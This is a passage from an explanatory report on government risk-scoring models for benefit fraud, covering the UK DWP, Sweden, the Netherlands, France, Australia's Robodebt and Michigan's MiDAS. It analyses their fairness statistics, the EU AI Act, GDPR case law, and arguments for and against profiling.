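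The savings are small too. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to a parliamentary spending watchdog, the department's then most senior official put them at less than £5 million over three years (Schofield, 2025). Staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model rated high-risk. DWP credits the model with helping to more than halve advances fraud, but it used other controls at the same time, and its estimates of that fraud are very uncertain. The ranges for 2021–22 (£20–85 million) and 2024–25 (£0–60 million) overlap.

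Schofield said that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. It infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics. The control sample shows that random referrals are possible, though it may be too small, or the checks too brief, to support a reliable national estimate.

### What the fairness assessment measures

DWP measures how likely a group's requests are to be referred, relative to a comparison group. It also compares groups on how likely staff are to refuse the advance after a referral. It counts every refusal as a correct referral, even if the applicant was honest but couldn't satisfy the employee.

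DWP considers the result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, since the model then refers more people from groups where staff confirm more of the referrals. It flags a mismatch for further attention. This test doesn't measure how many honest people the model refers, which also depends on the share of referrals that staff refuse. DWP publishes only ratios, so the last column below assumes that staff refuse 40 per cent of referrals in each comparison group.

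| Group | Compared with | Referred | Refused after referral | Referred, then approved (40% assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.4 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 75 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
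| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

DWP rates the result for couples as good because both ratios are below 1. Yet after a referral, staff refuse couples only about a quarter as often as single claimants. If staff refuse more than about a fifth of the single claimants referred, the model refers a larger share of couples than of single claimants for checks that end in approval.

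The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so their legitimate requests were also more than twice as likely to be held up. DWP treated this as a reason to retrain the model, although staff confirmed about the same share of referrals in both groups, which many analysts would accept as fair.

The oldest group is the best real example here of how a learned model can treat rare claimants. People over 66 receive Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits. They made up 0.1 per cent of the requests in the analysis, but were referred at 49 times the younger group's rate. DWP advises caution because the sample is small, and the exact ratio is indeed uncertain, but chance can't explain a difference this large. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's study of internal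 documents, puts the number of advance requests scored each year at almost a million, which implies roughly 1,000 from this group. At the younger group's rate, no more than about 20 of them would be referred. DWP doesn't explain the cause, but the low refusal rate suggests that the model wrongly scored households as suspicious because they were unusual.

### The department's grounds for continuing

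DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or harm and that keeping the model was proportionate. Its reasons were that a person reviewed every referral, the model performed better than chance and payments were delayed only briefly. It also acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

The reported one-day delay is a median, so up to half of those approved after a referral may have waited longer. The average delay among the slowest tenth would be more informative about people who need the money for food.

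The department could test only one protected characteristic, age. It requires answers to its equality questions from at least 70 per cent of claimants, and too few of those referred had responded. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). That slightly overstates the problem, because the department could survey a sample of referred claimants or use other official records. But without some such effort, the lack of evidence about race or sex should not reassure anyone.

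Trendall also counts 17 fields that DWP withheld from its transparency record because, it said, fraudsters could use the information. The cost of building and running the model isn't public either. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity, questions whether such a small saving justifies the tool. DWP sent the committee a follow-up letter in July about an assessment of the model's effectiveness (*Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

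Disparities also appeared in an earlier internal analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment then either.

One outside body, the IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of European citizens in Britain, has since visited the department and looked at part of the model. It was satisfied that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor, but could not publish the details because they are classified. This finding makes deliberate use of nationality unlikely, but it doesn't explain why the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other inputs, such as a short history in British records, could have the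 same effect.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

An agency that has spent years on a model will find reasons to keep it after a bad result, so it helps to decide before launch which results would end its use. DWP could base that decision on its existing definition of a "notable" disparity, which is a ratio outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. In 2024–25, the referral-rate ratios for four age groups and for non-UK nationals were above that range. But DWP does not commit to any specific action when it finds a notable disparity. Its published triggers for retraining include no figures, and it names no result that would make it switch the model off.

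Good stop conditions have to allow for false alarms. If an agency tests 20 groups every week, and each test is independent and has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each week. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers the work of Britain's public spending auditor, reports that DWP was running its fairness analysis weekly at one stage. An agency could require a large gap in two successive periods before it stops, but this would leave a real problem in place for longer.

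Agencies face a harder decision when a group is too small to measure. Ten reviewed cases will never be enough to prove either harm or safety, so an agency that requires proof of harm before it stops using the model will always continue, and one that requires proof of safety before it continues will always stop. An agency could avoid this problem by leaving very small groups out of the model and handling them through ordinary checks. For claimants over 66, that would mean roughly 1,000 requests a year. Fraudsters might then claim to be 67, but the agency can verify a date of birth more easily than it can correct a score.

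To stop using a model, an agency also needs a fallback. If the only alternative is an appointment for everyone, switching off the advances model would delay far more people than it would help, and managers will hesitate. An agency that keeps a simpler procedure ready, such as random selection among requests, can act on a bad result the same week.

### The trial for Targeted Case Reviews

In autumn 2026 it emerged that DWP was testing machine learning on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. Millions of claimants will go through one in the coming years, according to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that a model is helping to choose which claims staff review. The new permanent secretary, Sarah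 Healey, said that the model's purpose was to help officials prioritise, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected. The article gives no figure for the expected performance.

Ben Spencer, a member of parliament, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply on 22 October, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the rates. The statement seems inconsistent with the above but can be accurate, because an advance request goes to an employee for a decision and a case review checks a claim for errors of any kind. But either can lead to an investigation, and the people affected cannot learn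 from the answer how often the models were right.

Critics of the reviews say that 21 per cent of them find a payment error. IBTimes UK attributes the figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, but doesn't give the data behind it. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 22 claimants, which is a good way to learn what a review is like but can't establish a national rate, so the figure needs another source before anyone relies on it. Even if the figure is correct, it can't show whether the selection works without a rate from random reviews for comparison.

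The department could settle this cheaply in the trial by reviewing some claims chosen by the model, some by its current method and some at random, without telling staff which is which, and publishing the results for each group. It has already hidden the source of each referral for advances, which is the difficult part.

### Sweden's parental benefit

In Sweden, an outside body found a problem years before the agency acted on it. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a machine-learning model to choose which claims to check for temporary parental benefit, which is paid to parents who stay at home with a sick child. In 2018 the state's social insurance inspectorate concluded that the model did not meet the requirement of equal treatment. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model.

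In 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data that the inspectorate had used. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others. The data were several years old by then, so they could not show how the current version behaved. Outsiders could not find out because the agency would not disclose how the model worked, arguing that people could use the details to avoid checks.

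Sweden's data protection authority opened an inspection in 2025, and the agency took the model out of use during the inspection. The inspectorate had good data and used it well, but it could only report its findings. The agency went on using the model to check parents with sick children for seven years after the inspectorate's report had judged it unequal.

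## What does the law require, and can a claimant challenge a score?

Sweden stopped using its parental benefit model only when an authority with legal powers began to inspect it. That authority enforces data protection law, which covers any automated scoring of people, whether an algorithm or an official set the weights. Human rights and equality law also apply to both kinds of system. The EU's AI Act, however, covers only systems that meet its definition of artificial intelligence.

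### Which systems count as AI

*AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a critique by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, reproduces the definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but doesn't have to, so a random forest that stays unchanged for years counts as much as a model that updates itself.

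The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes systems that run only on hand-written rules. Recital 12, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System*, leaves out systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude such systems, and the law firm Stevens & Bolton quotes their phrase "fixed human-programmed rules".

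Catalonia's employability table is therefore probably exempt from the AI Act, because people chose its weights, while the random forest that outperformed it would be covered. Suppose an agency's points table gave one point for every change of address, with no cap. The woman who moved between refuges eight times would get eight points and probably a visit from an investigator, and the Act would not help her. The exemption makes some sense, because the people who wrote the table can explain it. But she can challenge a rule only if she knows about it, and an agency can keep a table secret just as it can a model.

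It is disputed whether simple statistical models count as AI systems. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) quotes a passage that excludes systems used to speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". An agency might conclude that its logistic model is exempt. ICCL disagrees, because the guidelines elsewhere exempt improving how a system runs but not adjusting its decision-making model. Fitting weights to past overpayments looks like adjusting the model.

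ICCL's reading fits the definition better, since an algorithm infers those weights from data. But the guidelines also treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and an agency that uses an old regression model could rely on that. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

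### High-risk systems and unforeseen cases

Most of the Act's duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. Frota points to one such use in Annex III, point 5(a), which covers AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for public assistance benefits. The full wording also covers granting, reducing, revoking and reclaiming benefits.

Point 5(a) probably covers models that choose people for fraud checks, though it does not mention them. Their purpose is to find benefits to reduce or reclaim. Point 5(a) also has no exception for detecting financial fraud, whereas the neighbouring point on credit scoring has an explicit one. An agency could argue that its model only sorts files for an official who evaluates eligibility. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but not if they profile people. No court has had to decide whether 5(a) covers fraud selection,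 because the duties do not apply yet.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using, unless they significantly changed the design before then.

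Several duties apply to cases the designers did not foresee. The provider, which can be a vendor or the agency itself, has to look for reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those the designers did not think of. Perhaps nobody at the agency thought of refuges, but a phone call to one would have revealed that residents sometimes move often. Before using the system, a public agency also has to assess its impact on fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The agency could learn about refuge residents this way if it consults claimants' advisers, but probably not if it copies a list of groups from an equality form.

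The Act also requires human oversight, which has worked unevenly in practice, and monitoring after launch. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers have to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This rule clearly covers models that update themselves. It is less clear whether it covers a model that an agency refits once a year, as Rotterdam did, although refitting can create the same feedback loop. A refit might instead count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A change does not count as one if the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

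A change in benefit law would not trigger a new assessment either, because the model stays the same. The agency would have to notice any resulting problem through monitoring. For benefit systems, providers carry out the compliance assessment themselves, so no outsider has to test the model on unusual households before launch.

### The judgment against SyRI

Until the AI Act's duties apply, claimants have to rely on older law. In 2020, a Dutch court ruled against SyRI under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. According to Frota's summary, the court found the interference with private life disproportionate and unforeseeable because the system was opaque and the authorities concentrated its use in poor areas.

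The government had not told people that it had scored them. Braun's *High-Risk Citizens*, which appeared before the judgment, reports that the ministry would not reveal its risk indicators. The ministry argued that if it did, potential lawbreakers would know which stored data to concentrate on.

A good hit rate would not have answered the court's objections to SyRI. The ministry had figures for only one project, in Capelle aan den IJssel, where 62 of 113 risk reports involved no violation. That is a hit rate of about 45 per cent, which doesn't look especially bad, but without a random sample for comparison nobody can say how much of it was due to the system.

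A ministry spokesman gave Braun an invented example of an unforeseen case. If the risk model did not recognise retirement homes, it might flag pensioners at the same address for possibly living together without reporting it. An analyst would notice this, discard the false signals and, as far as possible, adjust the model. This is sensible and would probably work for a home with 80 residents, but three women registered at an unmarked refuge would be harder to spot. Outsiders could not check how often analysts caught such errors. The spokesman called the risk model "pre-defined", so people may well have written its rules by hand, but human rights law applied whether or not they had.

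### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Agencies usually reply that an official makes the decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice weakened that reply in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that the calculation is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A welfare agency's score could likewise count as an automated decision if the official who opens an investigation draws strongly on it.

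Winning this argument might not end the use of a system, because a government could respond with new legislation. Article 22 allows national law to authorise fully automated decisions if that law includes suitable safeguards for the people affected.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on how much a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach its result, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

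The agency could tell the woman in the refuge that she would have scored 29 per cent instead of 93 if her record had shown three moves. She would then know which fact to explain. The agency can make this comparison by changing the record and running the model again, which is as easy for a forest of 500 trees as for a logistic model. The comparison would not tell her why moves should count against her.

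This right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, so an agency may also avoid it by convincing a court that an official makes the decision. The AI Act gives a wider right to people significantly affected by decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if an official makes the decision.

### The French family benefits model

France's national family benefits fund, Cnaf, oversees 101 local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households. *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (Cnaf, 2026) describes the model Cnaf has used since January 2026 to choose households for checks. The model is a logistic regression used to identify households likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months.

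According to Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là*, the previous version had been trained on data from 2015 to 2017. In March 2025 France extended pre-filled income declarations to everyone who claims the minimum income benefit (RSA) or the in-work benefit (prime d'activité). Cnaf saw that this changed which errors people could make, so the new system has one model for periods before pre-filling and another for periods after it. Using two models is a good way to handle a known reform, but the old version kept scoring people for about ten months after the change, until the new one replaced it.

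La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, leads a legal case against the model. Its *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, gives many of the published weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the number by which a fact multiplies the odds of an overpayment.

| Fact about the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
|---|---|---|
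| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits between €200 and €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose a household receives €300 a month in in-work benefit and €700 in benefits altogether, and has gone on and off RSA twice. Without these facts, its risk under the newer model would be 3 per cent. Together they multiply its odds by 2.6 × 1.8 × 1.8, or about 8.4, which raises its risk to 21 per cent. If none of them applied and its income were twice the minimum wage, its risk would be about 1 per cent.

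Many French households probably resemble this one, so the model is not extrapolating. The published list shows that Cnaf excluded addresses, so the eight moves made by the woman in the refuge would not raise her score directly. But her score would rise if fleeing interrupted her work and she went on and off RSA.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 15 organisations began the case in October 2024 and ten more had joined by January 2026. The organisations, which include Amnesty International's French section, want the court to end the scoring. They argue that it breaches Article 22 and discriminates against protected groups.

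Their case under Article 22 depends on how closely officials follow the score. Cnaf stresses that the algorithm prompted less than 1 per cent of its 31.5 million checks in 2024, but most of those checks were automatic. The algorithm prompted 6.5 per cent, or roughly 160,000, of the 2.5 million checks in which staff examined documents or met the claimant. Cnaf also says that an inspector decides whether to open each check, and can consider other information and practical matters such as the route of a day's visits.

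La Quadrature du Net replies that inspectors work from lists sorted by score. It quotes the minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, which record that staff check almost all the files in the top 1 per cent. For those files, the score seems to determine who faces a check. In the same minutes, the committee warned of a real risk that the score would count as an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment.

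The court would still have to find that a check affects people significantly. In support of that finding, Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* lists home visits, questions to neighbours and suspended benefits among the things a check can involve. La Quadrature du Net makes a weaker argument, that a score with no significant effect would be unnecessary and therefore unlawful anyway. This doesn't quite follow, because a score could make checks more efficient even if each check were only a minor burden.

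The claimants' best evidence of discrimination is a study that Cnaf's statisticians completed in October 2025. They compared the households with the highest 5 per cent of scores with all recipients in 2024, under both the old model and the new one. According to the brief, single parents, especially women, were over-represented among the high-scoring households. So were unemployed people, low-income households, and households in which the claimant or partner came from outside the EU. These differences remained under the new model, even though it uses neither gender nor nationality.

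Cnaf's opponents quote it as disputing that the study is reliable or significant. They answer that the study covers all recipients, which rules out sampling error. They are right about that, but the study doesn't show whether the scores for these groups are too high. As in Rotterdam, finding out would require results from random checks, and Cnaf carries out some.

Cnaf has a reasonable explanation for much of the pattern. Clubic reports the agency as saying that errors are more frequent with RSA and in-work benefit because these depend on incomes that people declare every quarter. A household with a large benefit can also be overpaid by €600 more easily than one with a small benefit. In its defence, Cnaf accepts that its targeting tends "by construction" to select low-income households more often than better-off ones, but says that it selects those with no income at all less often. It also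 argues that the family and income details it uses are indispensable for calculating benefits.

La Quadrature du Net objects that a fact can be lawful to use in calculating a benefit but unlawful to use in choosing whom to investigate. Its direct discrimination claim rests on this argument, because French law protects people from less favourable treatment on grounds that include family situation and economic vulnerability. If the court accepts the argument in full, it would be hard to target errors in means-tested benefits at all, with or without machine learning. A narrower ruling could require Cnaf to show that its targeting is proportionate compared with alternatives. Cnaf's ethics committee already expected a debate about random checks to be hard to avoid.

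The Défenseur des droits, France's ombudsman, supports the claimants' claim of indirect discrimination, which arises when apparently neutral criteria disadvantage a protected group without good reason. Génération-NT quotes the ombudsman's opinion that a presumption of indirect discrimination "seems established". Such a presumption requires the agency to justify the difference.

Replacing the model complicated the case. The claimants had challenged a system that used the 2018 model, but they had still not seen that model's weights when they filed their brief on 30 January 2026. They therefore also asked the court to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of what the new model does. The court was due to close the written phase in January, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring. The case appears to have been undecided in early December 2026.

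### Secrecy and complexity

Journalists who had the file for Rotterdam's machine-learning model could observe its parameters, contrary to Frota's claim that nobody can observe such a model's parameters. The French model is a regression with readable weights, but claimants spent years trying to see them because they were kept secret.

| System | Method | Outsiders' access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
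| SyRI | Undisclosed risk model | None to the indicators | Challenge the secrecy itself |
| Older French versions | Logistic regression | Partly redacted code from 2023 | Simulate scores for invented households |
| French model of 2026 | Logistic regression | Code and weights | Calculate a score and see what each fact adds |
| Rotterdam | 500 trees | Model file, code and training data | Change a fact and measure the effect |

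In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, Bastien Le Querrec, legal officer of La Quadrature du Net, recalls that France's Cnaf refused to release its algorithm's code, saying this would compromise the fight against fraud. In December 2022 the commission that advises on access to documents accepted this argument for the current version but not for older ones. Cnaf released two old versions in 2023, with some criteria blacked out because it still used them.

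The group then simulated households and found that those with more signs of poverty scored higher. In the parliamentary question *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, Couturier writes that that algorithm added coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89 and converted the total into a score from 0 to 1. In a logistic model, a coefficient of +0.89 multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

A complex model can be hard to understand even after it is made public. Readers can see every weight in the French list, but outsiders have to test Rotterdam's model case by case. Publishing either model's weights also doesn't show where they came from. Cnaf has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the weights partly reflect whom investigators chose to visit in the past.

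### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

Cnaf, the Dutch ministry and the Danish and Swedish authorities have all justified secrecy by saying that disclosure would help people manipulate the system. This concern can be valid. In Colombia, local officials manipulated poverty scores once they knew the formula. The risk depends on which facts a person can change without being caught or losing money.

Most of the French inputs are hard to exploit. A family cannot easily hide a child's age from the office that pays benefits for that child, and giving up in-work benefit to lower a score would cost more than most people could gain. One input to the newer model is whether a person repeatedly reduces the income figures pre-filled on their declarations. Someone who knew this might reduce them less often or by smaller amounts, so the agency has a better case for keeping that input's exact cut-offs secret.

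Cnaf has weakened its argument for total secrecy by publishing the weights of its current model, but according to La Quadrature du Net, it was still defending the secrecy of its code in a court filing five days later. If disclosure helps fraudsters, Cnaf's hit rate should fall as they adapt, although the switch to a new model will make the cause of any fall hard to identify.

Secrecy can also prolong disputes that disclosure would settle. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the British legal campaign group Foxglove, describes its three-year investigation with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. The two groups suspected that an algorithm was unfairly targeting disabled claimants. They ended the case because they learned that caseworkers do not see the scores and could not show that the algorithm decided any claim. Foxglove argues that the Department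 for Work and Pensions should have published these facts before it introduced the algorithm. Publishing them would not have settled whether the selection is fair, but the campaigners could have started with that question three years earlier.

An agency can give a court or regulator the full model without publishing it. After checking a claimant, it can tell them which facts led to the check. The 2025 judgment similarly requires a company that withholds information as a trade secret to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

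### What a claimant needs

To challenge her score, the woman in the refuge first has to find out that a model selected her. An ordinary letter asking for proof of address would not reveal this. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), a French empirical study, notes that people in France hear little about challenges to automated decisions, although these decisions are increasingly common. Amnesty International says a widespread lack of transparency leaves people unable to challenge risk profiling.

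She then needs to see the record that the model used. If it wrongly listed eight moves, data protection law would entitle her to have it corrected. But her record is accurate, and she disputes the conclusion that moving often makes an overpayment likely. To challenge that, she needs to know how the moves affected her score, and she needs the version of the model that scored her. An agency that retrains its model or lets it update itself therefore has to keep old versions and their inputs.

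Next, she has to reach an official who can accept her explanation and stop the check. The Défenseur des droits has a report on how much humans really intervene in "partially automated" decisions and what explanations people receive. She also needs a safe way to prove that she lives in a refuge, and to keep her payments while the official considers her explanation.

Even then, she would have corrected only her own case. To show that a model treats refuge residents unfairly as a group, she would need other people's scores and outcomes, which no individual right of access gives her. The French claimants got their group data because Cnaf had given the study to its ethics committee, on which some of them sit. Refuge residents have no such seat, and if no field in the agency's files identifies them, the agency could not produce the figures even if it wanted to.

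## Would written rules, or no profiling at all, be safer?

The points table spared the woman in the refuge a check only because it happened to cap the points for moves. Written rules can treat people badly when nobody has planned for their situation, as public systems in Australia, the United States, the Netherlands and Serbia show. None of the failures described below came from a learned model.

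### A year's wages divided by 26

People on Australian benefits report what they earn each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme compared those reports with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures differed and the person did not send payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year. It then charged a debt for every fortnight in which this average made the benefit look too high.

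Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights and nothing for the other 16. She claims benefit only while she has no work. The benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, so she correctly receives 16 × $600, or $9,600. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. On that income her benefit would be

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175

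The system concludes that she received $425 too much in each of the 16 fortnights and bills her for $6,800. She owes nothing.

The calculation is correct for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight but wrong when pay varies, as it typically does for people who claim a benefit for only part of the year.

Amnesty International puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 400,000. It credits the figure to a royal commission that reported in 2023, though its footnote cites a 2022 news article. No compliance officer intervened when the system checked people's data. Amnesty records at least two deaths by suicide.

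The national rollout began in 2016, and people were complaining publicly within months. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The government kept relying on averages until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It promised refunds the next year. Anyone with payslips could disprove the debt with simple arithmetic, but claimants had to find the payslips themselves, and some were years old.

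A learned model might not have avoided this. One trained on debts the agency had calculated by averaging would have learned to pick out seasonal workers.

### Michigan, the Dutch student grant and Serbia

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system called MiDAS. Gilman (2020), in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*, reports that the state adopted the $47 million system in 2013 and that it made about 48,000 fraud accusations, five times as many as the previous system. Programmers had set it to flag fraud when a claimant's information conflicted with employers' or government records. It made no allowance for honest mistakes, and the agency fed it incomplete data. Without human review, the state demanded repayment with interest and penalties of four times the alleged debt.

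A state review of roughly 22,000 cases decided entirely by computer later found 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong. That percentage applies only to the reviewed cases, not to all 48,000. Michigan stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after about two years.

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents. It chose whose addresses to check using a profile with three criteria: type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. The profile did not allow for a young student who had moved to an aunt's flat a few streets from their parents. DUO used it from 2012 until journalists exposed it in 2023, and the government later set aside money to compensate more than 10,000 students.

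DUO's rule had only three criteria and was easy to read, but DUO did not disclose it to students. The agency had also documented so little that auditors could not tell who had chosen the criteria or why. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, tested each criterion separately and found no statistical support for using age or type of education. Distance helped predict misuse of the grant, but it was so closely linked to migration background that the auditors considered it unsuitable.

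Serbia's Social Card registry, launched in 2022, combines official records on people who claim social assistance. Frota gives an estimate of 22,000 to 27,000 people excluded, disproportionately Roma and people with disabilities. Some records still listed cars that claimants had sold for scrap long before. Officials treated money that people made by collecting recyclable waste to survive as ordinary earnings, and counted a donation towards a funeral as income. Social workers could have corrected such errors after a home visit, but the new system reduced their discretion to do so. A 2023 Amnesty International investigation found that some officials could not override notifications they considered clearly wrong.

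| System | Situation the rule did not provide for | People affected | Time until discovery or correction | Did a written rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Pay that varies over the year | About 400,000 | Complaints within months, about three years to stop | Easy to disprove, slow to stop |
| MiDAS | Honest mistakes, incomplete records | About 48,000 accusations | About two years to stop | Reviewers could recheck each conflict |
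| DUO | Students who really live near their parents | More than 10,000 due compensation | About 11 years | Not while it was secret; easy to test afterwards |
| Social Card | Old or misleading records | Estimated 22,000–27,000 | Public investigation in the following year | Errors were plain, but staff lacked discretion |

Written rules made these errors easier to prove, but did not reliably lead anyone to notice them sooner or act faster. They also make it easier to identify who was harmed once an authority decides to make amends. Australia could look up which debts were based on averages and cancel them all. Rotterdam could not produce a comparable list, because none of its model's 500 decision trees contains a single faulty condition that explains who should not have been investigated. But one error in a written rule harms everyone in the same position at once.

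Rules can also fail people who are not accused of anything. Australia is changing its disability insurance scheme so that assessments lead to standard packages of support. Frota reports that staff and advocates warn the new system will miss needs that fit none of the categories.

### The argument for a ban

Amnesty International's proposed ban on risk profiling covers both written rules and machine-learning models, whether they are used to determine eligibility or detect fraud. Human review would not exempt a system, because the agency has already singled the person out before the review begins.

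Amnesty first argues that fraud requires intent, which benefit records do not show, so agencies use mistakes as a substitute. It contrasts this with credit card fraud, where a bank compares a purchase with the cardholder's own habits and can phone to ask whether it was genuine. A benefit agency instead compares a household with other households, and it may take years and a court case to establish whether someone cheated.

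This is a good objection to any model meant to find fraudsters. It is weaker against one meant to find overpayments, like the French model, because reviewers can often establish an overpayment from documents. A random sample can then show how common overpayments are. Amnesty replies, correctly, that even a random sample reflects social inequality. People with irregular shifts have more income changes to report and so more chances to make a mistake. But the money they received in error is still an overpayment. The agency should avoid treating them as suspects when it could send a corrected calculation.

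The next premise is that individual lives are hard to predict. Amnesty's main evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The organizers gave 160 research teams detailed data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers kept the answers for some families back and scored each model on them with

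R² = 1 − (model's squared errors / squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1 and guessing the average scores about 0. The best models scored roughly 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four inputs did almost as well as the most complex models. Amnesty also cites a 2024 follow-up study, which concluded that such unpredictability should be expected even with large datasets, and that administrative records may be less useful than survey answers.

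The Challenge is strong evidence that we should not expect a more complex algorithm to predict what will happen to a family six years ahead. A fraud check is different because it is used to assess whether a payment already made was wrong. Amnesty acknowledges this difference but says that both kinds of system apply a group's statistics to an individual.

A model with a low R² can still be useful for choosing whom to check. The invented agency described earlier had 200 frauds among 10,000 claimants, and its model found 80 of them in 1,000 checks, four times as many as random checks would find. If we use the fraud rate of each person's group, flagged or unflagged, as their predicted risk, the R² is only about 0.02. Such a model predicts almost nothing about any one person, as Amnesty emphasizes, but it also finds many more frauds, as supporters of profiling emphasize.

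A flagged person faces an investigation because of what other people with similar records did. Amnesty argues that this denies individuals the chance to defy the trend and weakens the presumption of innocence. It also cites American legal scholarship on the Supreme Court's refusal to accept group averages as a defence of race and sex discrimination. According to the same scholarship, it is hard to imagine government functioning without any statistical generalizations. An age limit for a pension is one such generalization. The objection is therefore strongest when the characteristics used for profiling are linked to ethnicity, sex or disability, or when the check itself is intrusive.

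Finally, Amnesty argues that technical fixes do not solve these problems, and gives Amsterdam's model as an example. It says current fairness methods at best spread the harm more evenly. But random selection, which Amnesty recommends, also works by spreading wrongful checks evenly, so an even spread must have some value. The better argument for random selection is that it spreads wrongful checks evenly across all groups, including those nobody thought to test.

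International human rights law requires very weighty reasons for treating people differently on grounds such as race, and saving money is not one of them. Amnesty considers profiling inaccurate, harmful and replaceable, so it concludes that no government could justify profiling under that law.

### How much better than chance?

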